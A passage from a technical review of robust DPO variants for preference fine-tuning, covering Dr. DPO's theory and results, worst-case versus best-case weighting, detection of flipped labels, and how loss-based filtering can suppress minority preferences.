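| KL worst case | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.93 |

Dr. DPO gives almost no weight to the flipped pair, while the worst case gives almost none to the correct one. The values differ from 0.1 and 1.0 because moving all the weight to one of two pairs incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07.

In the paper, the log-likelihoods add up to −1.1 with equal weights and −0.2 with Dr. DPO's weights. Wu and colleagues note that −0.2 is greater and conclude that the weights qualify as a worst-case distribution. But a greater log-likelihood means a better fit, so Dr. DPO's weights reduce the total loss from 1.1 to 0.2.

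### The distributions that the theorem covers

The paper's Theorem 4.2 is supposed to guarantee that, for any distribution in the ambiguity set, the expected loss is with high probability at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of training pairs grows.

Suppose a very large training set consists of equal numbers of pairs like the two in the example. The limit is then 0.17. A distribution that gives a share q of its weight to the badly fitted pairs has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.9q, which is within the limit only if q is at most 0.077. For the training data, q is 0.5 and the loss is 0.55, so the theorem fails. The training data belong to every ambiguity set because their divergence from themselves is zero.

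It also fails for most of the rest of the set. At β′ = 0.1, the corresponding radius is 0.692, just below the 0.693 needed to include every possible q.

The error is again one of sign. The proof defines the loss under Q as the expected log-likelihood, without the minus sign that the Dr. DPO loss has, and shows that no distribution in the set has a higher log-likelihood than the best one. Once the sign is correct, the inequality turns around:

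E_Q[ℓ] ≥ Dr. DPO loss − β′ KL(Q‖P).

This is a lower limit on the loss, so it can't reassure a developer that the loss will be small.

Wu and colleagues suggest thinking of Q as an "ideal" distribution with the correct rankings. If that distribution omits the flipped pair, its loss is 0.1 and the theorem's limit of 0.17 holds. But this assumes that the badly fitted pair is the wrong one. If its label were a screen-reader user's real choice, the ideal distribution would include it, and the limit would fail. It would also fail if someone corrected the flipped label instead of dropping the pair. The corrected pair would have a loss of 0.46, making the average 0.28. No reweighting of the observed pairs can produce that distribution, because the corrected pair isn't among them.

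### Dr. DPO's pull

Since ℓ = −log p, the factor exp(−ℓ/β′) equals p^(1/β′). Each pair's pull is therefore proportional to

p^(1/β′) · (1 − p).

Under Dr. DPO, a pair's pull peaks at p = 1/(1 + β′) and falls toward zero as the fit gets worse. In Example A, with pairs at p = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the worst-fitted pair supplies 60% of the total pull under DPO. Under Dr. DPO, it supplies 39% when β′ is 2, 21% when β′ is 1, and 4% when β′ is 0.5.

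Wu and colleagues describe a β′ of 0.5 as conservative and a β′ of 2 as risk-tolerant. These descriptions are right if the risk is a wrong label. For someone worried about a preference shift, 0.5 is the riskier choice because it neglects rare preferences more.

By this formula, a flipped pair's pull vanishes as p approaches 0 if other pairs keep the average of p^(1/β′) well above zero. This is hard to reconcile with Fujisawa and colleagues' claim that Dr. DPO isn't redescending.

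At the recommended setting, β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss becomes −log E[p], the negative logarithm of the average fit. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, minimizing this loss means maximizing the average of p, which is the same as minimizing the average of 1 − p. Over a full dataset, Dr. DPO at its default setting therefore has the same minimizer as the symmetric loss 1 − p.

The result for symmetric losses then applies, and it explains without a worst-case argument why Dr. DPO tolerates random flips when there is enough data. It applies only at β′ = 1, because p^(1/β′) and (1 − p)^(1/β′) add up to a constant only at that value.

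Like 1 − p, Dr. DPO at this setting loses the strength of a preference, and in Example B it pushes the probability of response A toward 1. For β′ above 1, training settles where the odds in favor of A are

(82/18)^(β′/(β′ − 1)).

At β′ = 2, the exponent is 2 and the odds are about 20.8, which gives a probability of 0.95. The formula for the odds is the worst-case formula with τ replaced by −β′, as expected for two methods that differ by a sign.

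When β′ is below 1, the result depends on where the model starts. With β′ = 0.5, training moves toward A only if the model already gives A a probability above 0.18. Below that, it moves toward B, even though 82% of the labels favor A. For a comparison on which the labels split 60:40, the threshold is 0.40. All pairs begin at 0.5, so training would start toward the majority label if the comparisons were independent. In a language model they share parameters, so early learning from other pairs could push the probability of the majority answer below the threshold.

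The published code takes the average within each training batch. A batch of one pair would give −β′ log exp(−ℓ/β′), which equals ℓ, so Dr. DPO would be the same as plain DPO. Wu and colleagues used batches of 64, which should be much closer to the full-data objective. A developer who splits a batch among several processors would need to combine the averages before taking the logarithm.

### Results on HH-RLHF

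Wu and colleagues' main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a model from 2023. They trained it for one pass on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF and for a second pass on the preference pairs, after flipping 0 to 40% of the labels at random. They kept β′ at 1 throughout. The first measure is accuracy, the percentage of test pairs on which the model's implicit reward agrees with the label:

| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
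|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 62.27 | 61.28 | 58.54 | 55.23 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.72 | 62.53 | 60.56 | 57.11 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 65.38 | 64.19 | 62.65 | 58.83 |

Dr. DPO is ahead at every flip rate, but its lead over DPO is already 2.6 points with no added flips and rises to only 3.6 points at 40%. Its accuracy falls by 7.4 points over that range, nearly as much as DPO's 8.4. Most of the advantage is therefore a general improvement. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead at 0% to wrong labels already in HH-RLHF. That is possible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of those labels from other effects of the loss. The large drop isn't surprising for a symmetric loss, because its guarantee assumes unlimited data.

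For the second measure, GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the responses labeled as chosen. Win rates, in percent, were:

| Method | 0% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| cDPO | 51.46 | 45.68 |
| rDPO | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 56.67 | 61.65 |

At 40% flips, Dr. DPO leads DPO by almost 13 points, the most impressive figure in the paper. Strangely, Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were wrong, which no account of noise tolerance predicts. In a second evaluation at a temperature of 0.7, Dr. DPO again rose, from 53.62 to 56.71, and DPO barely changed, from 48.30 to 48.49. Since plain DPO lost nothing from 40% flips in that test, the test can't show much about protection against them, and the accuracy figures are better evidence.

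Two of the checks rule out simple explanations for the gains. At a 40% flip rate, the KL divergence from the reference model was 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO, so Dr. DPO's gains didn't come from moving further from its reference. Its accuracy was also higher than DPO's at every value of β the researchers tried. The best β′ fell as the flip rate rose, as expected if a smaller β′ discounts wrong labels more.

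Without added flips, Dr. DPO had a win rate of 63.67% on Llama-2-13B, compared with 60.54% for rDPO and 59.05% for DPO. On the TL;DR summaries, the gap between Dr. DPO and DPO was much wider at a sampling temperature of 0.5, with win rates of 71.29% and 46.70%. At a temperature of 1, the rates were 27.75% and 21.28%. Label noise alone is unlikely to cause a gap of nearly 25 points on unmodified data, and the gap might partly reflect settings that suited DPO badly.

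Wu and colleagues also tested what they call ambiguous data, which they made by masking or replacing 5 to 15% of the tokens in HH-RLHF. Dr. DPO was 0.4 to 1.8 points more accurate than DPO. Damaged text is a different problem from the ambiguity of the bean recipes, where both responses are readable.

### Corruption before training and shift after it

"Robust" is still an acceptable word for Dr. DPO, because statisticians and optimization researchers use it to mean different things. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the difference to the order of events.

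In distributionally robust optimization, which includes KLDPO, an adversary sees the finished model and picks the population on which the model does worst, so the developer has to minimize the maximum loss.

In robust statistics, the adversary moves first, corrupting the data before the developer sees them. The population that the model will serve stays the same. The developer now has a chance to undo the damage, and can search for a plausible clean distribution near the corrupted one. If clean data are easier to fit than corrupted data, it makes sense to look for the distribution with the lowest loss:

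min over θ of [ min over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ)] ].

Suppose we want a single number to represent five measurements: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The mean, 22, minimizes the average squared distance. If the 100 is a typing error, the median, 3, is a better answer because it discounts the point that fits worst. If the 100 is a real value that could become common, someone who wants to limit the largest possible error would concentrate on the extremes and choose 50.5, halfway between them.

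The history of the terms adds to the confusion. According to Blanchet and colleagues, the statistician George Box introduced "robustness" in 1953 for procedures that are insensitive to departures from ideal assumptions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) report in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Peter Huber coined "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods of coping with outliers, but they define distributionally robust optimization by the worst distribution in the ambiguity set. Wu and colleagues' phrase would suit Dr. DPO in Huber's sense, but they cite the later formal framework.

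### Choosing the most favorable distribution

Jiang and Xie (2021) develop a theory of best-case weighting in *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*. In the version published in 2024, they explain that they developed it because worst-case methods used alone overemphasize outliers with very large or even infinite losses.

They show that this approach reproduces several classical estimators. For the median, they minimize

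Σ ω_i (θ − ξ_i)²

over both the estimate θ and the positive weights ω, subject to Σ 1/ω_i = n², where the ξ_i are the n observations. For a fixed θ, the best weights are inversely proportional to each observation's distance from θ. With those weights, the sum equals the square of the average distance. The θ with the smallest average distance is the median. In the example, the 100 ends up with very little weight, although nobody has marked it as an error.

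Best-case problems are harder to solve. A loss is convex if its graph curves upward everywhere, so that following the slope downhill leads to the lowest value. The larger of two convex functions is also convex, but the smaller can have two separate valleys. *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (Jiang and Xie, 2024) studies this difficulty. Example B with β′ = 0.5 is a small case, with one valley at certainty for A and another at certainty for B.

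Researchers disagree about whether best-case training should be called robust. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, call it "antithetical to a robust formulation". They object that its supporters justify it by its resemblance to known estimators instead of deriving its protection from first principles.

Chan and colleagues instead start from a confidence set, the collection of distributions that could plausibly have produced the data. The set must allow for sampling error and for an adversary who may have moved up to a share α of the probability anywhere. They construct the smallest set that contains the true distribution with the desired probability, then take the worst case over it.

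If the true distribution could be anything, this set includes distributions with extra weight on arbitrarily bad examples. The worst case then emphasizes high losses, and it is infinite for a loss with no upper limit, such as DPO's. This changes if the true distribution belongs to a known family. For example, if measurements follow a bell curve of known width, a value like 100 among single digits is almost impossible without corruption. Most of the distributions that overweight bad examples then drop out of the set, so the worst case no longer tends to emphasize high losses. For a broad class of such families, Chan and colleagues prove that their set is never wider than a confidence set built on Huber's classical estimator from 1964.

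Both traditions can thus start from a confidence set, but they differ in how much they assume about clean data. Without such assumptions, no method can distinguish a planted outlier from a real observation. For preference data, a developer would need to know something like how often people honestly choose the response that a well-trained model ranks lower. Dr. DPO makes no explicit assumption about this, but its weights are appropriate only if such honest choices are rare.

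### What each direction can guarantee

The earlier example with screen-reader users shows what the two objectives reveal about a trained model. Model 1 has losses of 0.2 on the majority's pairs and 2.0 on the minority's 5%, and Model 2 has 0.3 on both. With β′ and τ set to 1, the results are:

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO objective | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Average loss | 0.29 | 0.30 |
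| KL worst-case objective | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Average loss if the minority grows to 20% | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Dr. DPO favors Model 1 by a wider margin than DPO does, while worst-case training picks Model 2.

The worst-case objective also comes with a guarantee. For every distribution Q made up of the same pairs,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ worst-case objective + τ KL(Q‖P).

Increasing the minority from 5% to 20% gives a divergence of 0.140. For Model 1, the limit is therefore 0.425 + 0.140 = 0.565, just above the actual loss of 0.56. A developer could have calculated this limit before the population changed.

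For Dr. DPO, the corresponding inequality guarantees only that Model 1's loss will be at least 0.10. The best-case objective is always at or below the average loss, so a low value is not evidence that the model will do well on a different population, or even that it fits the training data well. For example, at β′ = 1, if 90% of pairs have p = 0.99 and the rest have p = 0.001, the Dr. DPO loss is 0.12, but the average DPO loss is 0.70, slightly worse than before training.

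The worst-case guarantee is also limited, because it assumes the labels are correct. If the 5% were flipped labels instead of screen-reader users' choices, Model 1 would be the better model.

### A defense of the name

Dr. DPO can reasonably be called robust. Wu and colleagues designed it to handle flipped labels, which enter the data before training. In the framework of Blanchet and colleagues, that is a problem for robust statistics. Minimizing over both the model and the distribution is a natural approach, because a loss that rose with every bad label would protect poorly against them.

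A best-case method can also provide a kind of worst-case guarantee. In an example from Blanchet and colleagues, an adversary corrupts a share of the data and a statistician tries to estimate the mean. The statistician is optimistic about which data are clean, and searches nearby distributions for the one with the lowest squared error. Whatever corruption the adversary chooses within its limits, the error of the resulting estimate grows with the amount of corruption no faster than it must for any method.

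That theorem doesn't extend to Dr. DPO, however. It concerns means, assumes that extreme values are rare in the clean data, and covers only searches among "resilient" distributions, whose means barely change when a small share of the data is removed. Dr. DPO has no such restriction. Yang and colleagues point out that Dr. DPO could go wrong if someone chooses which labels to flip. Once a model has fitted the flipped labels, the correct labels that contradict them have high losses, so Dr. DPO reduces their weight. In later tests with chosen flips, they found that Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO.

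Dr. DPO's guarantee comes from its symmetry at β′ = 1 and covers only random flips, so the method can be called "robust to random label noise" but not "worst-case" robust. A developer who chose it to protect users with rare preferences would instead put those users at a disadvantage.

Jiang and Xie propose combining the two kinds of protection, using the best case to handle outliers and the worst case to maintain performance on new data. DORO, an earlier method with the same structure, drops the highest losses and takes the worst case over the rest.

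### The methods side by side

The table below orders the methods by the share of the total pull they give the worst-fitted pair in Example A. In Example B, 82% of the recorded labels favor response A, but 90% of people prefer it. The last column shows the probability of response A at which each method would settle in Example B if the model started at 0.5 and could fit that comparison separately. A value of 1 means that the margin keeps growing.

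| Method | Pull, up to a constant | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | (1 − p)/p | 1% | 10% | 89% | 0.68 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 1 − p − ε | 0% | 33% | 67% | 0.76 |
| DPO | 1 − p | 7% | 33% | 60% | 0.82 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | p^γ(1 − p)(1 + γ log p) | 8% | 37% | 56% | 0.84 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 12% | 33% | 55% | 0.90 |
| Exact likelihood, ε = 0.1 | p(1 − p)/[ε + (1 − 2ε)p] | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.90 |
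| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | √p (1 − p) | 13% | 48% | 39% | 0.95 |
| ROPO's loss, α = 14 | (1 − p)(1 + αp) | 18% | 53% | 29% | 0.98 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, and the loss 1 − p | p(1 − p) | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | p²(1 − p)² | 10% | 79% | 10% | 1 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 | p²(1 − p) | 38% | 58% | 4% | 1 |

WDPO is not in the table because it adds a penalty on sensitivity to the input, and the size of that penalty depends on the model as well as on p. The ROPO row leaves out ROPO's filter and rejection sampling.

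In this table, the less a method pulls on the worst-fitted pair, the more confident it becomes about A. In Example B, labels for A outnumber labels for B by about 4.6 to 1, so training settles when each label for B pulls about 4.6 times as hard as each label for A. KLDPO reaches that point early because its pull grows quickly as the fit gets worse. ROPO's loss reaches it only when the model is almost certain of A, and the symmetric losses never reach it because they pull equally hard on both labels.

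Only rDPO and the exact likelihood settle at the true 90%, and both need the correct flip rate to do so. DPO would be accurate if the true split were 82:18 and no labels were flipped, and KLDPO would be accurate if the model were going to serve people who split 68:32.

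## Whether a bad fit reveals a wrong label

In Example A, KLDPO gives the worst-fitted pair 89% of the total pull, while Hölder-DPO gives it 10%. The better choice depends largely on how often such pairs have flipped labels. Researchers can measure this by flipping some labels themselves, training a model, and checking where the flipped pairs fall in a ranking of all pairs by loss. Ranking by margin gives the same order, because the DPO loss always falls as the margin rises.

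### Close calls

Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about when the DPO loss puts a clean pair below a flipped one. Suppose the flip rate is 30% and people split 60:40 on each of two comparisons. One label names the majority's choice. The other named it too, until a flip reversed it. A model trained to the optimum on such data gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.54, so the clean label has a fit of 0.54 and the flipped one a fit of 0.46. If the model's probabilities can be off by δ, the clean label's fit could be as low as 0.54 − δ and the flipped label's as high as 0.46 + δ. The order is certain only if δ is below 0.04, or 4 percentage points. In general, the condition is

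δ < [(1 − 2ε)/2] · (P₁ + P₂ − 1),

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of people who prefer the majority's choice in the two comparisons. With 90:10 splits and a 10% flip rate, as in Example B, the limit is 32 points, so the theorem is mainly a warning about close calls.

Liang and colleagues derive a limit of 50 points for the symmetric loss 1 − p, whatever the split or flip rate. They conclude that this loss can distinguish flipped pairs from clean ones and that DPO's loss has trouble doing so. But for any given model, both losses rank the pairs identically, because both fall as p rises. The limits differ only because the two losses have different optima. With 1 − p, the optimal probability for the majority's choice is 1, and being within 50 points of that means giving it more than 0.5. In this example, the optimum for DPO's loss is 0.54, and being within 4 points of that also means more than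 0.5, so both theorems require the model to rank the majority's choice first. Changing the loss improves detection only if it leads the model to rank more comparisons correctly.

Even a model that meets the condition would detect flips poorly here, because the theorem leaves out honest minority votes. Suppose annotators split 60:40 on a comparison and 30% of the labels are flipped. Out of 100 labels, 46 are for the minority's choice, and 28 of those are honest while 18 are flips. Another 12 flips turn minority votes into labels for the majority's choice, and the model fits those labels well. Discarding all 46 badly fitted labels would remove more honest labels than flips and would miss 12 of the 30 flips.

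Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest error rate any detector could achieve if it knew the true margin m. When the prior chance of a flip is 50%, that rate is 1/(1 + e^|m|), which equals the share of people who prefer the less popular response. It is 40% for a 60:40 comparison and 10% for a 90:10 one. Finding every flip among n pairs with one label each requires margins of about log n. For 20,000 pairs, that is a margin of about 10, at which only one person in 20,000 would choose the other response.

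### How many flips the loss catches

Liang and colleagues also tested detection on Llama-2-7B, using TL;DR summaries with some labels flipped. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest losses, the share that ROPO discards, flipped pairs made up 60% for the model trained with ROPO and about 34% for the model trained with DPO. A random sample would contain flipped pairs at about the same rate as the full dataset, which is 20% or 40% in the paper's main experiments. The DPO model's losses would therefore be somewhat informative at a 20% flip rate but worse than a random draw at 40%.

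Part of ROPO's advantage may come from discarding pairs during training, which keeps their losses high whether or not their labels are correct.

Luo and colleagues measured how well their method, RW-DPO, detects wrong labels in tests on UltraFeedback with Qwen2.5-1.5B. RW-DPO flags a pair when the model contradicts its label strongly enough. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, studied reward models built on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. They flipped 40% of the labels and checked how many of the flipped pairs were among the 40% of pairs with the highest losses.

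| | Luo and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 10–30% | 40% |
| Flipped labels caught | 30–31% | 78% |
| Clean labels caught by mistake | 11–13% | 15% |
| Flips among the labels caught | 24–50% | 78% |

In the language model, flipped labels were about two and a half times as likely as clean ones to be flagged. When 20% of the 20,000 or so labels were flipped, the flags caught roughly 1,200 flipped labels and 1,900 clean ones. The share of flags that were correct rose with the flip rate mainly because there were more flips to find. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reports a similarly modest signal at a 20% flip rate, where a random flipped pair looked more suspicious than a random clean one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

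The reward model did much better, but its result may not hold for DPO's implicit rewards. The two tests also used different base models and flip rates, so they don't show which difference mattered most.

Detection can be very accurate under favorable conditions. In a simulation by Luo and colleagues, RW-DPO caught 95% of the flipped labels and flagged only 0.8% of the clean ones. The flips occurred only on comparisons where at least 97% of people would agree, and the fitted model had the same form as the process that generated the data. However, *RLTHF*, which ranks pairs by a reward model's scores, reports that wrong human labels were mixed in with the pairs that were hardest to annotate. Real errors are therefore likely to be harder to find than the uniformly random flips normally used to test detection.

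### When to measure the loss

At the start of DPO training, all pairs have the same loss, so the loss can't be used to identify wrong labels. The first margins reflect the patterns the model learns fastest. Cho and colleagues run plain DPO for a while before correcting any labels, because they consider early margins too weak to rely on. Late in training, the model may have memorized some flipped labels, and the loss on those pairs no longer stands out.

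The evidence on when in training detection works best is mixed. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the share of flagged pairs that were in fact mislabeled rose from 17–42% after one pass over the data to 24–50% after two. Liang and colleagues found that the losses of clean and flipped pairs were already similar under DPO and became more similar from the first pass to the second. Memorization is a likely reason for the difference, because Luo and colleagues reduced the weight of suspect pairs and trained only a small set of added parameters, both of which make memorization harder.

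The way Liang and colleagues measured the loss may also have contributed. After the second pass, they used the model from the end of the first pass as the reference, so the new loss measured only what the second pass had changed. If the model had learned to reject a flipped label during the first pass, the second measurement wouldn't show it.

Using low losses to find correctly labeled examples is an older idea from image classification. Co-teaching, a method from 2018, trains two networks that each pick low-loss examples for the other to train on. A photograph of a cat usually has one correct label, but honest annotators can disagree about which of two responses is better.

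In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) score each pair only with models that haven't trained on it, so that memorization doesn't hide difficult pairs. They split the data in half at random, train one model on each half, and measure each model's loss on the other half. They do this three times and average each pair's three losses to get its "validation loss." This requires training six extra models, but a pair with a flipped label can't get a low score just because a model memorized it.

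### Difficult pairs with correct labels

Gao and colleagues argue that some correctly labeled pairs do harm because they are too difficult for the model. They first checked whether difficulty is consistent across runs. For each of 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. Models learned the pairs in much the same order across 40 runs, which used four models and different samples of the training data. Pairs learned later also had higher validation losses, with correlations of about 0.93. This consistency doesn't rule out wrong labels, since a label that contradicts an obvious preference would be hard to fit in every run.

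They then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7K, a smaller and cleaner dataset. All four did better without the pairs that had the highest validation losses. On UltraFeedback, including those pairs reduced the win rate by 9.4%. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little difference, so the improvement came from leaving out the difficult ones.

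To test whether wrong labels were responsible, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the most difficult 40% of Argilla-7K and trained Mistral-7B on the modified data. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause. But flipping a whole group helps only if more than half of its labels are wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, 34% of the tail had flipped labels, so flipping the entire tail would have made 66% of it wrong. The test rules out a mostly mislabeled group, but a third of the labels could still be wrong.

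*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had assumed that most labels were wrong in a much smaller group, the 10% of pairs with the lowest average preference difference. Both views could be right, because wrong labels may be concentrated among the lowest-ranked pairs, so that their share falls as the group grows.

A more selective correction also did little. When researchers flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that contradicted the reward model ArmoRM's scores, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B. Selective DPO, which trains only on the easiest half of the pairs, reached 27.1% and 24.9%. Gao and colleagues took the baseline DPO scores from an earlier paper and chose the 50% cutoff after tests on the same benchmark's prompts, so part of this lead may come from tuning. The correction may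 also have missed errors that ArmoRM shares with the original labels.

Larger models could use more of the data. A 3-billion-parameter model performed best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter model performed best when trained on the easiest 81%. This suggests that the larger model learned from correctly labeled pairs that were too difficult for the smaller one. But each model ranked the pairs by its own difficulty scores, so the larger one may also have ranked more of the mislabeled pairs last, which would let it train on more pairs before reaching them.

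The paper's examples suggest a mixture of causes. The three examples near the 60% mark, where Mistral's performance began to fall, have correct labels but test other skills. One asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. At least two of the three most difficult examples look mislabeled. One of these asks whether a sentence follows from a text about World Cup tickets. The rejected response is just "Yes." The chosen one begins "Oh my gosh!" and never gives a clear answer. The rejected responses in the three easiest pairs use a similar childish style. The model had learned to reject that style, so its poor fit to this pair probably does reflect a wrong label.

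Another way to check the labels of high-loss pairs is to train a reward model on them. Zhang, Jing and colleagues tracked each pair's loss over several passes through HH-RLHF, then trained reward models on different subsets half the size of the dataset and used each to train a language model. GPT-4 compared the language models' answers with reference responses. On harmlessness prompts, the model trained with the high-loss subset won 34% of comparisons and lost 20%. If most labels in that subset had been backwards, the model should have learned to give harmful answers and lost more often than it won. On helpfulness prompts, it did lose more often, winning 20% and losing 30%. The model trained with low-loss pairs did better on both kinds of prompt. The model trained with pairs whose losses fluctuated strongly did worst on helpfulness, and the researchers found that this subset included pairs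 whose two answers people had trouble telling apart.

### Why difficulty weakens the case for extra weight

Giving a badly fitted pair more weight won't teach a model the preference if the model lacks the necessary skill. Suppose a small model can't add 15-digit numbers, and it trains on a pair where the chosen response is a bare equation and the rejected one is a sentence with the wrong sum. Extra weight could teach the model to memorize the answer or to prefer bare equations, but it wouldn't teach addition. A larger model that can add might learn the intended preference from the same pair.

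So a pair can harm training even when its label is correct, and poor results from high-loss pairs are not evidence that their labels are wrong. These results are evidence against giving every badly fitted pair more weight, at least when the goal is a higher average win rate. Gao and colleagues didn't test the models on a population with different preferences, the situation worst-case training is meant for.

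Leaving out difficult pairs can also weaken a model's skills. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Selective DPO scored lower than DPO with all four models, by 0.8 to 15.9 points. The largest drop was for Mistral, from 30.4% to 14.5%. Gao and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the missing math examples and partly to the answer format, since the model often lost credit for correct answers written in a conversational style. Training Mistral on 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

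In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a pair's value depends on the model. They estimate this value with an influence score, the dot product of the pair's gradient and the average gradient on a set of validation pairs. If the score is positive, a small training step on the pair should also reduce the validation loss.

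Their test used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, and 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After each pass, they divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. Training on the middle third worked best. The low-influence third made the models worse, and the average margin on 300 test pairs fell below zero. With the high-influence third, the average margin kept rising, but the test loss eventually rose too, a sign that the models were overfitting to some preferences at the expense of others.

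The researchers consider the low-influence pairs likely to be noisy or ambiguous. But they didn't deliberately flip any labels, and a negative influence score only means that a pair pulls the model away from what the validation pairs favor on average. If most validation pairs come from people who like headings, a screen-reader user's correct label may get a negative score. Margins and influence scores were also correlated, at 0.67 for Llama-3.2-1B, so badly fitted pairs tended to have low influence. Whether a label is flipped doesn't depend on the model, so a score that changes with the model can't settle whether a label is wrong, though it can help a developer choose training data.

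### What happens to minority preferences

Suppose 1,000 pairs include 50 from screen-reader users, who prefer plain text, and 950 from people who prefer headings. Random flips reverse 10% of the labels in each group. As in the earlier comparison of two models, the trained model has a loss of 2.0 on the minority's correct labels and 0.2 on the majority's. The four kinds of label then have these losses:

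| Pairs | Number | Fit p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-reader users, correct label | 45 | 0.14 | 2.00 |
| Majority, flipped label | 95 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Majority, correct label | 855 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Screen-reader users, flipped label | 5 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

A filter that drops the 100 pairs with the highest losses removes all 45 of the minority's correct labels and 55 flipped labels. It works well by the usual measure, because 55% of the discarded labels are wrong, compared with 10% in the whole dataset. Yet the only remaining pairs from screen-reader users are the five with flipped labels, which train the model to favor headings for these users.

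Real losses vary within each group, so a real filter would rarely remove every correct label from a minority. The prompt may also mention the screen reader, in which case the model could learn when the usual preference doesn't apply. But the example shows why a filter with a good detection rate can still remove minority preferences.

A filter can distort the preferences a model learns even when no labels are flipped and people simply disagree. If 60% of labels favor one response and a filter discards a fifth of all labels, every discarded label could come from the other 40%. The remaining labels would then split 75:25, and a model trained on them would overstate the majority's preference.

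Direct evidence of such losses in DPO is scarce. The detection studies count flipped and clean labels without reporting whose preferences the clean ones expressed, and the studies of difficult pairs report mainly overall performance. The Filipino translation suggests such a loss, because a filter that removed such pairs would hurt users who write in Filipino, but it involves a rare skill rather than a minority opinion. The closest measurement is the earlier DORO result on celebrity photographs, where dropping too much data hurt the worst-off group.

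### The self-confirming loop

If a model's loss determines which pairs it trains on, training can reinforce the model's mistakes. Suppose the model learns early on that people like headings. The screen-reader user's label then has a high loss, so the method reduces its weight. The model then trains mostly on pairs that favor headings and becomes more confident, which raises the loss on the screen-reader user's label and makes it look even more like an error in the next pass. Meanwhile, the average loss on the retained pairs falls, which looks like progress to the developer.

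Wrong labels can start the same loop if they follow a pattern, such as favoring long answers. The model learns the pattern, and the method then gives less weight to the correctly labeled pairs that contradict it.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested self-selection directly. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models. One version presented the pairs from easy to difficult without filtering. Another also dropped the highest-loss pairs in each batch, as judged by the model itself. In their own method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, two models train side by side and each selects low-loss pairs for the other. Accuracies, in percent, were:

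| Training | 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Easy-to-difficult order, no filter | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Filter based on the model's own losses | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Two models filtering for each other | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

At every flip rate, filtering by the model's own losses did worse than not filtering. The gap was largest at 40% flips, where a filter had the most wrong labels to remove. Having less data doesn't explain the result, because the paired models also discarded high-loss pairs and did best. Zhang, Jing and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias. The pattern fits that explanation, but they didn't track which correct labels the model wrongly discarded.

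A second model helps when it makes different mistakes from the first. If both models train on the same data and learn that people like headings, both will have a high loss on the screen-reader user's label, and each will leave it out of the other's training data.

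## How the methods fare when labels are flipped

Researchers have mostly tested each robust version of DPO on the problem it addresses, which is preference shifts for the worst-case methods KLDPO and WDPO, and random label flips for rDPO and Dr. DPO. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared all four on the same data with the same flipped labels. The ranking depended heavily on which labels they flipped.

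### One dataset, three kinds of flips

The experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset based on Reddit votes, and involved no text generation. A small frozen embedding model turned each prompt and response into 384 numbers. The policy scored a response by a weighted sum of these numbers, and training changed only the 384 weights. Most of the theory covers log-linear policies like this one. They also train quickly, so the main experiments took about two hours on one Apple computer.

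The embedding model read at most 256 tokens of prompt and response together. In 35,256 pairs, the two responses had identical features, so the policy could learn nothing from those pairs. This probably happened because a long prompt had used up the limit.

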